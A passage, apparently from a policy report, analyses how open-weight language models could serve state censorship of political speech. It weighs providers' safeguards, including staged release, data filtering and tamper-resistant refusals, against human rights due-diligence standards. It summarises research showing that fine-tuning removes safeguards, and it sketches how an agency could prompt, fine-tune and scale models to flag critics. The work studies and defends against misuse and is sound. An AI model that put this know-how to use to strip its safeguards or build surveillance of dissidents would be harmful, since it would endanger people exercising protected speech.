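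The state is paying to close that gap. In 2023 the education ministry set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing to develop language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. According to its website, the laboratory aims to build a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would find topics, follow trends, analyse sentiment and give early warning. It wants to apply the same work to countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme, some of which have Uyghur or Tibetan communities. In Tibet, the Lhasa authorities announced a project on Tibetan-language models in June 2025, and three months later a branch of China Mobile sought a contractor to move a Tibetan-language model onto Huawei servers.

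The funding, the research programme and the procurement notice are documented, but the claims about what the platform can do come from the laboratory itself. Ryan and colleagues write that the government is "in some cases already testing" such systems, but their examples from the university are of research and development, and they give no example of police acting on a flagged Uyghur post. They also do not name a base model for the laboratory's work. Fine-tuning an open model on Tibetan text would be a cheap way to begin, but it is a guess that the laboratory did this.

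Models' weakness in these languages gives speakers some protection, which may not last. A provider that improves its next model's Uyghur will help Uyghur schoolchildren and translators, but will also make the laboratory's work easier. Ryan and colleagues mention a government service platform in the border city of Khorgos that already answers in Uyghur and Kazakh, and they attribute it to DeepSeek.

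### How well open models sort posts

None of these cases has a measured error rate. The nearest substitute is a test of ordinary moderation in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models on 3,306 English posts from the social network Bluesky. Bluesky's moderators had labelled some of the posts rude, intolerant or threatening and left others unlabelled, and two of the researchers checked part of the sample themselves. The researchers gave each model the platform's one-sentence definition of each offence and asked for a yes or a no. Three of the models had open weights and were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The other four, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were closed. The researchers did not fine-tune any of the models.

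| | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of offending posts flagged | 81–97% | 72–98% |
| Specificity: share of harmless posts left alone | 91–100% | 93–99% |

The open models did about as well as the closed ones. The models agreed with Bluesky's moderators on rudeness 84–91% of the time, about as often as the human judges agreed with one another.

Political speech may be harder to classify. The test covered only English and no political categories, and the models saw each post without the surrounding conversation. People who fear censorship also disguise what they mean. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Nathan Law (2026), a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, describes the resulting "authoritarian data problem": the more a state represses speech, the fewer examples of dissent it has for training its systems. Foreign posts only partly fill the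 gap, because people on X do not use the puns and euphemisms that people use on Weibo. Some protests also leave no text for a model to read, as when protesters held up blank sheets of paper against China's strict COVID-19 measures.

### Models made for moderation

A contractor can start from a model built to sort text instead of a general chatbot. Several companies publish such models, mainly so that other developers can screen their chatbots' inputs and outputs.

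The most flexible of these models take their rules from the user. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that take a written policy and a piece of content, and return a decision with the reasoning behind it. Because the policy is supplied as input rather than learned in training, an operator can change it at any time. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum might use the models to find posts about cheating, or a review site to find fake reviews. Both models have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and the larger one fits on a single H100, a data-centre chip, according to its download page, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*.

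OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models make many mistakes. In a test described in OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the ordinary gpt-oss models and 43.2% for GPT-5. The test applied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and the models are too slow and costly to run on everything a large platform publishes. OpenAI also warns that the models' written reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy. A police officer reading it may mistake a fluent explanation for evidence.

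Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has its categories built in. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes models in three sizes, released under Apache 2.0, that cover 119 languages and dialects. The "Politically Sensitive Topics" category covers only deliberate, demonstrably false claims about government actions, historical events or public figures that could deceive the public or cause social harm. The model grades content as safe, controversial or unsafe, and an operator who wants to flag more content can treat everything controversial as unsafe.

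Moderation models can also misclassify text about local politics. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) found that regional political terms were among the main causes of existing models' errors on Taiwanese text, along with local slang and the mixing of Taiwanese Hokkien with Mandarin. The three researchers, who work for a Taiwanese telecoms company, made a better model for Taiwan by fine-tuning Meta's Llama Guard on about 16,000 local examples, using a single workstation. A ministry could use the same method with different labels to monitor political speech.

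*SingGuard* (2026), a paper on another moderation model, shows how broad such labels can be. Its political category includes "subversive political advocacy", which covers advocacy aimed at fundamentally changing an existing political system. In a one-party state, this would include a peaceful call for free elections, which Article 19 protects. Another heading covers insults and malicious caricatures of political leaders. Under General Comment No. 34, insulting a public figure is not sufficient reason for a penalty.

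There are still good reasons to publish such models. A small forum with two volunteer moderators needs help finding threats, and an open model can provide it without sending members' posts to another company. Some legitimate moderation is also political. An election commission may want to find posts that give voters the wrong polling day, and a model that refused all policies about elections would be useless for this. As with Heron's prompts, the written policy and what the operator does with the matches distinguish legitimate moderation from repression.

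### Why most flags are wrong

A model that is highly accurate on a test can still produce mostly false alarms, because the posts a censor is looking for are rare. Suppose the ministry runs 10 million posts through Heron, and 10,000 of them (0.1%) are the kind it wants to find. Heron catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, which is within the range Chou and colleagues measured for open models.

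| | Posts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Not targeted | 9,990,000 | 199,800 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 209,300 |

Only 9,500 of the 209,300 flags, or about 4.5%, are correct, so the ministry gets 21 false alarms for every correct flag. These figures are illustrative, but targeted posts can be even rarer. In the 4.3 million English posts that Chou and colleagues first sampled, Bluesky's moderators had applied the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats only 261 times. The researchers had to search for more offending posts to have enough for their test, so the test does not show how many false alarms a model would raise on a normal day.

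At a 2% error rate, someone who wrote 100 harmless posts would have an 87% chance of being flagged at least once if the errors fell at random. The errors probably fall more heavily on people who write about politics without breaking any rule, such as a reporter who quotes a protest slogan or a loyal citizen who complains about it. Those people may never find out they were flagged, in which case they cannot contest it. Law recounts how a WeChat user joked to a colleague about Xi Jinping and immortality, and the message never reached the colleague.

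The 9,500 flags are correct only in the sense that the posts match the ministry's instructions. If those instructions target lawful criticism, each correct flag exposes someone to punishment for exercising a right. A more accurate Heron would flag fewer people by mistake, but it would also identify more critics.

The system would still be useful to the ministry even though only 4.5% of its flags are correct. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each post gets through 960 in an eight-hour day. Reading all 10 million would take about 10,400 working days, while reading only the flagged posts would take 218. The ministry could cut the work further by running the flagged posts through a second model. If that model had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 69% of the remaining flags would be correct. But two models are likely to misclassify some of the same posts, such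 as sarcastic jokes, so the real gain would be smaller.

Chinese companies divide this work between AI and people. Ryan and colleagues describe a Baidu product in which AI sorts material into high-risk and standard queues, and people then handle satire, coded speech and anything else that depends on context. In 2025, employers advertising for content reviewers still asked for "political acumen", often offering 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840). Ryan and colleagues expect companies to rely less on people as AI advances.

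Human review gives limited protection to people who are flagged. A reviewer can clear a recipe that Heron misclassified as a call to march, but must apply the ministry's rule and has no way to record an objection to the rule itself. Deletion also takes so little effort that a ministry may skip the review and accept the errors. Where reviewers are used, their decisions become training data. Baidu says that it feeds them back into its models, and in the advertisements that Ryan and colleagues read, reviewers were asked to help improve the system. A ministry with its own copy of Heron can do the same by using each corrected flag as an example in the next round of fine-tuning.

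## What a provider can control before and after release

A ministry that retrains its own copy of Heron needs nothing more from the provider, and the provider cannot take the copy back. A provider that keeps a model closed can still release it later, but it cannot undo a release, so its most effective choices come before the upload.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, developed *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* from a 2024 workshop with the code-hosting company GitHub. The document lists 15 measures: ten to prevent harm, two to detect it and three to respond to it. Providers hold or share the main responsibility for 12 of them. The other three, which include penalising users who break the rules, fall to hosting platforms and to the companies that adapt models or build products on them.

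Partnership on AI also distinguishes deliberate misuse from reckless use by people who are misguided or uninformed. Good instructions can greatly reduce reckless use. But a ministry that monitors its critics does so deliberately, so a measure helps against it only if it still works when someone tries to bypass it.

### Whether to publish, and in which sizes and languages

A provider can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which lets it know who its customers are and close the account of a ministry that uses the model for repression. Barring theft, this is the only choice that reliably keeps a particular model off the ministry's machines. However, it also prevents everyone else from running the model on their own machines, and the ministry can quickly download a rival's model instead.

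Publishing only the smaller versions as a compromise would probably do little to prevent repressive use by state agencies. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open models take so much computing power and skill to run and retrain that the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors. State agencies usually have those resources, and they don't need the largest model to sort posts. The code in Operation Peer Review named a Llama model with eight billion weights, and in Chou and colleagues' moderation test small open models did about as well as closed ones.

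By a rough calculation, two data-centre chips could run a model with eight billion weights fast enough to read ten million posts a day. A model reads text in word fragments called tokens and performs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. If a post and its instructions come to 300 tokens, ten million posts come to 3 billion tokens and take about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations to read. One chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would finish in 33 hours, and two would finish in about 17.

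Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) recommends that providers take more precautions as their models become more capable. This makes sense for weapons and hacking risks, but it means the guidance recommends the fewest precautions for small models that are good enough to use for censorship.

The choice of languages matters more. If a provider leaves Tibetan out of its training text, the model's poor performance in Tibetan continues to protect speakers, but only until the state collects enough text to fine-tune the model itself. Tibetan speakers also lose a useful model. A provider could at least consult Tibetan speakers' organisations, including those in exile, before making this decision for them.

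### Staged and gated access

In a staged release, the provider widens access step by step. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines, describes a sequence in which a limited group first uses the model on the provider's servers, then the public gets monitored access, and finally the provider may release the weights. One intermediate step is hosted fine-tuning, where customers train the model on their own examples but the provider keeps the weights and can watch for abuse and cut a customer off.

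The Chinese company Z.ai staged the release of its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026. It said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay, eWeek reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Tse and colleagues present the release as an example for others, but Z.ai co-wrote their framework with Concordia AI. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how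 people modified or used the model after publication.

In computer security, a two-week delay gives software makers time to repair flaws before attackers get the model. The delay does not protect people who have already criticised a government official, because they have nothing to repair and a ministry can download the model when the two weeks end. The hosted stage might still produce a warning if a contractor tested its dashboard there, much as the makers of the Qianyue tool revealed themselves to OpenAI.

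A gated release puts a lasting condition on the download, such as registration or approval. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on a model's demonstrated safety and the risks of its context. But when a model is downloaded, the provider knows only the context that the applicant chooses to describe. Heron's contractor could register under its own name and give "customer analytics" as its purpose, which would be only partly true. The provider also approves each user only once, and any approved user can pass the file on.

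Until recently, staging was rare. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues looked for it in the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models from 2025 for *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) and found no mention of it. (A company may of course do things that it doesn't document.)

### Leaving material out of the training data

Before release, a provider can filter the training data so that a model never learns information it could later reveal. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* on biology relevant to biological weapons, using harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous ones. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and the others on filtered text. The strictest filter discarded every document containing two or more terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8% of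 the main training text. A less strict version sent some of the flagged documents to another model, which decided which ones to keep.

The filtered models did poorly on the biology questions but as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training, on 300 million tokens, meant to teach them the missing material. That is more than ten times as much as models with earlier defences withstood. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

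An attacker can still teach the model what it lacks, but must first find the material. O'Brien and colleagues note that the public dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls data curation the safeguard currently hardest to remove after release.

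Results of filtering training data vary with how a developer does it. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's filtering for its gpt-oss models was ineffective. A more basic weakness is that the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still answer biology questions when the prompt included a text containing the answer.

### Safeguards added after training

Late in training, most models learn to refuse harmful requests, and further training can undo this. Thinking Machines doesn't treat refusals as a durable safeguard for an open model. Researchers have therefore tried to give models refusals or knowledge gaps that survive fine-tuning.

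Efforts to make open models resist tampering have had little success so far. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of steps of hostile training, but according to Casper and colleagues, the best last for several hundred when other teams test them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models, including five whose makers had added special defences, against nine kinds of tampering. At least one kind made each model unsafe while leaving most of its general ability intact.

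Casper and colleagues conclude that enough effort will undo any safeguard, and that the realistic aim is to make removing it burdensome. That burden may deter a teenager or a small criminal group, but a security ministry with engineers and a budget could easily manage the effort.

### Why censorship is harder to prevent than weapons

*Deep Ignorance* also considers why filtering worked for biology when other teams had found that filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models behave better. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the reason is the difference between knowledge and behaviour. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in a small share of documents, so a developer can remove those documents. Rudeness and willingness to help with a bad request don't depend on any particular fact. This hypothesis fits the results, and it suggests that the ability to censor would be hard to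 filter out, because Heron learned to distinguish complaints from praise by training on ordinary text of every kind.

Suppose Heron's provider removes all political text from the training data anyway. Heron would then have no information about the banned party, but the ministry could describe the party, its leaders and its slogans in the prompt. The filtered biology models had the same weakness, since they could use whatever information their users gave them. A voter who asked Heron how the parties differed would also get a poor answer. The result would be a model lacking political information, which is close to what China's rules on training data already encourage.

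The provider could instead train Heron to refuse to label posts by their attitude to the government. A city office that sorts complaints about rubbish collection and a newspaper that sorts readers' letters would then lose a useful tool, and Liu and colleagues could not have used Heron to study how models classify political criticism. The ministry could remove the refusal by retraining its copy, which the newspaper probably wouldn't do.

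A provider also cannot remove a model's ability to refuse requests. A bank's chatbot has to refuse medical questions, and a school's has to refuse to write pupils' essays. Huawei used the same ability when it taught R1 to avoid politics. A model that nobody could teach to refuse would be useless to the bank and more dangerous in other ways, because safety training consists largely of teaching refusals.

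A provider can decline to build a government's political rules into its models. It can avoid training a model to refuse requests on a government's behalf, and it can release moderation models without a ready-made category for "subversive" advocacy. A ministry would then have to write its own rules and examples instead of getting them from the provider, though this wouldn't take it long.

### Documentation, updates and reports

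After publication, the provider can still use the model card, the description that accompanies the weights, to list intended uses, known faults and any political limits it trained into the model. This takes little effort and helps developers who modify the model in good faith. A ministry that wants the model for repression can ignore those warnings, and if the card gives accuracy for each language, that information may even help the ministry choose which model to use.

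Withholding updates does not stop a ministry from using a model it has already downloaded. The copy will work as well as it did when the ministry got it, although it will gradually fall behind on slang and events. If the provider releases its next model to everyone, the ministry can get that too. Partnership on AI advises providers to decide in advance when they would stop supporting a model or change its licence, but concedes that they cannot shut down systems other people have built with the weights.

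Refusing help matters when the provider has a contract with the customer, as Alibaba does with those who use Qwen through its cloud. The provider can then stop hosting the model, providing custom training or sending engineers, which gives it what human rights standards call leverage.

A provider has to learn of abuse before it can act on it. Partnership on AI recommends secure channels through which outsiders can report harm, and protection for employees who report it. A contractor's employee or a journalist who discovers a system on a private server has to know about the channel and trust it. Tse and colleagues add that abuse of hosted models can hint at what people are doing with downloaded ones, and they want companies to share warnings. OpenAI gave such a warning when it reported finding Llama in the Qianyue code.

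A provider that receives a credible report can confirm that the model is its own, refuse further business with the contractor and alert the hosting platforms, but these steps do not stop the dashboard from running.

### Identifying a derivative's parent

Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights even if they have the same design. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a fine-tuned model's weights still resemble the original's. Statistical tests can use this resemblance to determine whether two models have a common origin, and researchers have reconstructed family trees of models from the weights alone. A provider can also plant an identifying mark in the weights before release. Tse and colleagues say that people can defeat both methods with some effort, but that both make anonymous misuse harder.

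Casper and colleagues report that current methods for tracing a model's origins do not work well on models made by merging several others, or on models trained to imitate another model's answers. Comparing the models on a platform the size of Hugging Face would also take millions of pairwise tests.

A simpler obstacle with a ministry's server is that the investigator needs access to the model. The best methods require the weights, and the others require at least the ability to query the model. If the weights leak, tracing can show that the file descends from Heron, which might matter to a reporter or a court, but it can't show who ran the file or what the prompt was. If the ministry never changed Heron, its file is identical to the published one, so there is no descent to trace.

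### What hosting platforms can take down

A hosting platform can delete a model's page, make it harder to find or suspend the uploader. Partnership on AI wants platforms to have a regular process for complaints, and suggests that some might review a model's documentation before publishing it. It also says such a review would slow down developers who work in public and might turn a neutral host into a publisher.

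The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, calls removing a released model a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Motivated ones can still find a copy that somebody stored or uploaded elsewhere. According to Partnership on AI, enforcement depends on accounts, so it reaches people who upload models more easily than people who download them.

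A ministry mostly downloads models and has no reason to upload its fine-tuned version. If it only wrote a prompt, it has no version to upload. A platform could remove a model that a company had openly built and advertised for finding dissidents, and the next ministry would then at least have to do that work itself. The platform could not sensibly remove Heron, because millions of people might be using it for other things. Platforms have more power over models that they also run for customers.

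### How much difference one release makes

A provider may say that its release changes nothing, since a repressive ministry would have found another model. A provider making this marginal-effect argument compares the harm after the release with the harm that would have happened anyway, and attributes only the difference to the release.

Before releasing its model Inkling, Thinking Machines ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access and retrained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The areas it named included weapons, hacking, self-harm and loss of control over AI. It did not name political monitoring, although the tests of general misuse may have touched on it.

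The argument is strong here. Chinese local governments were buying reports on public opinion long before language models existed, and a ministry without Heron could use keyword searches, older classifiers, other open models or more staff. But how much Heron helps depends heavily on which of these alternatives it is compared with. In the earlier example, reviewers needed about 10,400 working days to read ten million posts and 218 days to read only the ones Heron flagged, so Heron saves more than 10,000 days compared with human readers alone. Suppose instead that the ministry already has a model as good as Heron, and a new release cuts the rate of false alarms from 2% to 1.5%. Reading the flagged posts then takes 166 days, so the new release saves only 52.

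The standard reply is that small contributions add up, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes this point about open releases in general. If five successive releases each cut false alarms by a quarter, the ministry's work falls from 218 days to 59. Together they save it 159 days, though no single release saves more than 52. Each provider also compares its release with a standard that earlier releases, possibly including its own, have raised.

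The reply doesn't prove that one provider would achieve much by holding back alone. If one of the five had held back and the other four had gone ahead, the ministry would have had 76 days of work instead of 59. Restraint works far better when the leading providers share it. A few companies supply most of the open models people use, so an agreement among them is conceivable, though nothing suggests that one is near.

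The marginal-effect argument is strong for ordinary sorting in English or Mandarin, where there are many substitutes. It is much weaker for the first good model in Uyghur, for a model with built-in political categories, and for a provider that helps the ministry install the system.

### Who gains from open weights and what gating costs them

A journalist with leaked police files can use an open model to translate and summarise them on an offline laptop. No company receives the files, so none can be forced to hand them over. A dissident can use the model without an account, a payment card or a log of questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists control over sensitive data and the ability to adapt models to under-resourced minority languages among the main benefits of open weights. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, more than any community of Tibetan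 speakers is likely to raise, but a few volunteers can fine-tune an existing one.

Open weights also let outsiders test models for political limits, as Ito and Takaguchi did, and try to remove those limits through further training, as Perplexity did.

Nobody has measured these benefits against the harm from monitoring, and a total would mean little because the benefits and the harm fall on different people. But we can compare how easily each side could manage without a given model. The ministry has staff, money and other suppliers. The journalist and the dissident have fewer resources and alternatives, so closing a general-purpose model would probably hurt them more than it would hurt the ministry.

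Gating can exclude legitimate users more readily than the surveillance contractors it is meant to stop. A contractor can supply a company registration and a plausible purpose within an hour. A Uyghur teacher in exile may have no institution to vouch for them, and a reporter may be unwilling to put their name on a list that a government could later demand or steal. Gating general-purpose text models to prevent political monitoring therefore seems to do more harm than good. Gating is easier to justify for a specialised tool that profiles people who write political posts, because few journalists or language teachers would need it.

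### The measures compared

The ratings below apply to an agency with competent engineers, its own servers and, except where noted, no contract with the provider.

| Measure | Cost to the provider | Who else is affected | Effect on a determined state agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not publishing the weights | High: loses users and influence | Everyone who needs a private or adaptable model | Blocks this model, but others are available |
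| Publishing only small versions | Moderate | Researchers and firms that need the largest model | Almost none for sorting posts |
| Leaving out a language | Low | Speakers of that language | Real but temporary, until the agency trains on its own text |
| Staged release | Low to moderate: delay and testing | Users who have to wait | A short delay and a small chance of exposure |
| Gated download | Moderate: checking applicants | People without institutions, or who need anonymity | Little, since a contractor can apply |
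| Filtering training data | Low in computation, higher in skilled work | Users who need the missing subject | Useful against weapons knowledge, almost none against sorting or refusing |
| Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning | Moderate, with some risk to quality | Users who meet mistaken refusals | A small extra expense |
| Documentation | Low | Honest modifiers, who benefit | None |
| Ending hosting, support or custom work | Lost revenue | Other customers, if the rule is too broad | Substantial for a direct customer, otherwise none |
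| Reporting channels | Low to moderate | Whistleblowers, who need protection | May expose the system but cannot stop it |
| Tracing a model's parent | Moderate | Modifiers, who lose some anonymity | None until someone obtains the weights or can question the model |
| Removal by a hosting platform | Low for the provider, higher for the platform | Legitimate users of the same model | None on existing copies, some delay for newcomers |

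## When human rights standards make a provider responsible

Few of these measures would stop a determined ministry. But under international human rights standards, a provider's responsibility depends on what it did, what it could have foreseen and how it acts once it knows about the harm, as well as on its power to stop that harm.

### The standards for companies

The most widely used standard is the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, companies of any size, wherever they work, should respect the rights set out in treaties that bind states, such as the Covenant. An AI company should therefore respect political speech and privacy, which Articles 19 and 17 of the Covenant protect. This responsibility is separate from legal liability, which mostly depends on national law.

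Under Principle 13, a company should avoid causing or contributing to harm through its own activities, and deal with such harm when it happens. It should also try to prevent or reduce harm directly linked to its products through a business relationship, even if it did not contribute to that harm. "Activities" include omissions, so a provider can fall short of the principle by failing to act.

Principle 17 calls for human rights due diligence, in which a company assesses actual and possible harm, acts on what it finds, tracks the results and tells people what it has done. Due diligence should start as early as possible and continue, because risks change. A company with too many customers to check individually can begin with the areas where the risk is greatest. Under Principle 19, the right response depends on how the company is involved in the harm and how much leverage it has.

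The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, makes similar recommendations. Its *Updated Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct* (2023) use the same categories of involvement as the Guiding Principles. Companies follow them voluntarily, though adhering governments have made a binding commitment to promote them. China is not one of those governments, but the Guidelines also address foreign companies operating in adhering countries, so they cover a Chinese provider's business in Germany or Japan. In February 2026, the OECD published *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which applies the Guidelines to companies that build, supply or use AI.

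### Cause, contribution and direct link

| Involvement | Meaning | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | The company's own conduct does the harm | Heron reveals private messages that its provider trained it on | Stop or prevent the harm, and repair what has happened |
| Contribution | The company substantially causes, facilitates or encourages another party to do the harm, or its conduct combines with others' to produce it | The provider trains Heron to find critics for a police unit | Stop or prevent its own part, help to repair the harm, and use leverage to reduce the rest |
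| Direct link | A business relationship ties the company's product to the harm, but the company did not contribute | An unknown contractor builds Heron into the ministry's dashboard | Use leverage, and try to gain more if it has too little; repairing the harm is optional |

The distinction between contributing to a harm and being directly linked to it matters most to a provider, because a company that contributes to a harm has to help repair it. A provider may have contributed even if someone else operated the model. *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020), from the UN human rights office's (OHCHR) B-Tech project on technology companies, treats some harm that third parties do with a company's product as harm the company causes or contributes to.

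Contribution is also broader than complicity in a crime. According to the United Nations, the usual international test for aiding a crime is knowingly giving practical help that has a substantial effect on it. The OECD also requires a contribution to be substantial, but its definition does not mention knowledge. A provider that should have foreseen the harm may therefore have contributed to it, even if no court would convict the provider. This does not reduce the ministry's responsibility, and the OECD says that responsibility should not shift from the party causing the harm to its supplier.

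### Whether an anonymous downloader is a business relationship

The OECD's definition of a business relationship does not require payment, a signed contract or prior contact, so a provider would find it difficult to argue that it has no relationship with a ministry that downloaded its model anonymously for free. In its official commentary on the Guidelines, the OECD (2023) includes relationships with entities that "receive, license, buy or use products or services from the enterprise". It also includes any state or non-state body directly linked to the company's products, and relationships "beyond contractual, 'first tier' or immediate relationships".

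The 2011 wording was less explicit. According to ECOFACT's *Updated OECD MNE Guidelines redefine business relationships*, it covered business partners, entities in the supply chain and other bodies directly linked to a company's operations, products or services. A provider could have argued that its supply chain included only its suppliers. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Updated OECD Guidelines reconfirm downstream application of due diligence* describes the new wording as stating more clearly that due diligence extends to customers and users.

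Heron's contractor and the ministry both fit the definition because they use the model for commercial or government work. A student who downloads Heron for fun does not, because the OECD generally excludes people acting for purposes unrelated to business, commerce or government. But the OECD says a company can still contribute to harm that such a person causes, which could matter if an unpaid party loyalist used Heron at home to compile a list of opposition supporters.

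The provider's objection still has some merit. The contractor copied Heron from the modifier's page, so it did not receive the model "from the enterprise" in the most literal sense. It also stretches the word "relationship" to include an organisation that the provider has no way of knowing exists. Campaigners have tried to apply the definition to other distant connections. OECD Watch's *Commentary Ch. II Paragraph 17* lists, beneath the text of the definition, complaints against FTSE Russell, MSCI and S&P Dow Jones, which compile share indices.

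Whether the provider has a business relationship with the ministry matters less than it may seem. If it does, the provider should use its leverage, but it has hardly any. If it doesn't, the provider should still avoid contributing to the harm, since a company can contribute without a business relationship.

The harm also has to involve the product. If the ministry used Heron only to translate canteen menus and used other software to find critics, the provider would have a relationship with the ministry but no direct link to the repression.

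### What the OECD's AI guidance adds

The OECD distinguishes companies that supply inputs such as data, code, computing power or money, companies that design, build, distribute or run AI systems, and companies that use those systems in their work. The second group covers distribution through any channel, "including the distribution of open-source software". (The OECD uses "deploying" to mean making a system available, so the provider deploys Heron and the ministry is a user.) Because the second group also includes companies that build models, a provider would gain little by arguing that open weights aren't open source or that a file of weights isn't a complete system. Companies that modify and redistribute models may belong in this group too, so Heron's modifier has its own due diligence to do.

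Due diligence has to cover reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. According to the OECD, one sign that misuse is foreseeable is a large number of reports of similar systems being misused. After OpenAI's accounts of the Qianyue tool and the police teams running local models, the provider of a capable text model can hardly call political monitoring unforeseeable. The provider therefore has to investigate the risk, but foreseeability alone doesn't make it a contributor to any later misuse. Otherwise, every provider of a good text model would contribute to every ministry's use of it.

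The OECD illustrates contribution with a surveillance vendor. Company X makes a system that monitors workers through cameras, emails, internal messages and the programs on their laptops. The system can flag people who often criticise the company, seem tired or behave aggressively towards colleagues. Company A, which has reportedly been fined for illegal union-busting and for monitoring workers without their informed consent, buys the system for a warehouse. It then uses the system's analysis in deciding to dismiss workers it believes are organising a union. Company X has contributed to the harm because it designed a system whose intended use was likely to harm people, built in too few safeguards, and sold it to a customer whose record made abuse more likely.

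In a variant, an academic institution gets access to the same system for a productivity study but also uses it to monitor its own employees without their informed consent. This time Company X has not substantially facilitated the harm, because the stated use was unlikely to hurt anyone and the institution was not foreseeably a high-risk customer.

The software and its missing safeguards are the same in both versions, so the result changes only because of the customer and the stated purpose. A provider that publishes weights for anyone to download learns neither. Heron's provider could say that it had no reason to suspect any particular downloader, but a provider that offers a model to everyone knows that police forces with worse records than Company A's can download it too. The design is therefore the more useful part of the example for open models, because the provider settles it before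 any customer appears.

A company's involvement can also change over time. In another of the OECD's examples, Company Y is developing a system to detect skin cancer and buys its training images from Company B. Company B's workers label graphic images without mental health support, and many report that the work has harmed them. Company Y is directly linked to that harm. If it keeps buying the images and does nothing to reduce the risk, it may come to contribute to the harm.

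### Four providers

Suppose a provider publishes Heron as a general-purpose model, and the ministry builds its dashboard with it without the provider's knowledge. The provider is not contributing to the arrests that follow, because it intended Heron for harmless uses, gave it no feature for finding critics and did not choose the ministry as a customer. But it is still directly linked to the arrests, so it should use whatever leverage it has once it finds out. If it never considered political monitoring before publishing, it has also failed in its due diligence, whether or not anyone misuses the model.

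Experts could still disagree about what counts as "substantial", because the OECD defines it only by excluding minor or trivial contributions. Heron's role is large if measured by how much of the ministry's work it does, but usually small under the marginal-effect argument. In the case of Company X, the OECD considers the intended use, the safeguards and the customer rather than either measure. Under that approach, an ordinary general-purpose release does not amount to contribution.

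The hardest case is a provider that learns of repressive use and then releases its next version unchanged, on the same terms and without a new assessment. Omissions count as activities under the Guiding Principles, and Company Y's involvement could grow through inaction. But Company Y keeps paying Company B, and that money supports the business that harms the workers. Heron's provider, by contrast, offers the ministry only what it offers everyone, and the ministry already has a working copy. Changing the new version might also achieve nothing, since no known technical measure would stop a ministry from sorting posts.

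The best test is probably how much the new version helps with the known abuse. If the ministry monitors Uyghur posts and the new version is mainly better at Uyghur, the provider is knowingly supplying a better tool for that monitoring and can reasonably be said to contribute to the abuse. If the new version is mainly better at mathematics, the provider is still only directly linked to the abuse. In either case, the provider should not have ignored the report.

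A provider's responsibility also depends on what it has learned. OpenAI reported publicly that the Qianyue code referred to Llama, but could not show that anyone had run the tool. This gave Meta enough reason to investigate, but did not establish that Llama had harmed anyone.

A provider that publishes a classifier with a label for political dissent is much closer to Company X. The label picks out speech that Article 19 protects, so harm is likely whenever a repressive government uses it. The provider should remove the label before release. If it doesn't, and police use the classifier to find critics, it has contributed to the harm. The category for "subversive political advocacy" in the SingGuard paper raises this problem.

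A tested label is more than a trivial contribution because it spares the ministry the work of writing and checking its own, though the provider might answer that the ministry could get the same result from a general model with one sentence of instructions. The case is more debatable if the classifier has another purpose. For example, researchers who study censorship need to find dissenting posts, and a platform may want to protect dissidents from organised false complaints. A provider with such a purpose could give the classifier to those users under an agreement instead of publishing it.

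A provider most clearly contributes to harm when its engineers help a security ministry train Heron to find critics. The provider knows the customer and the purpose, and its work goes directly into the harmful system. It should end the project, help repair any harm already done and use the contract to prevent more. If its own staff ran the system and chose whom to report, it could be causing the harm together with the ministry.

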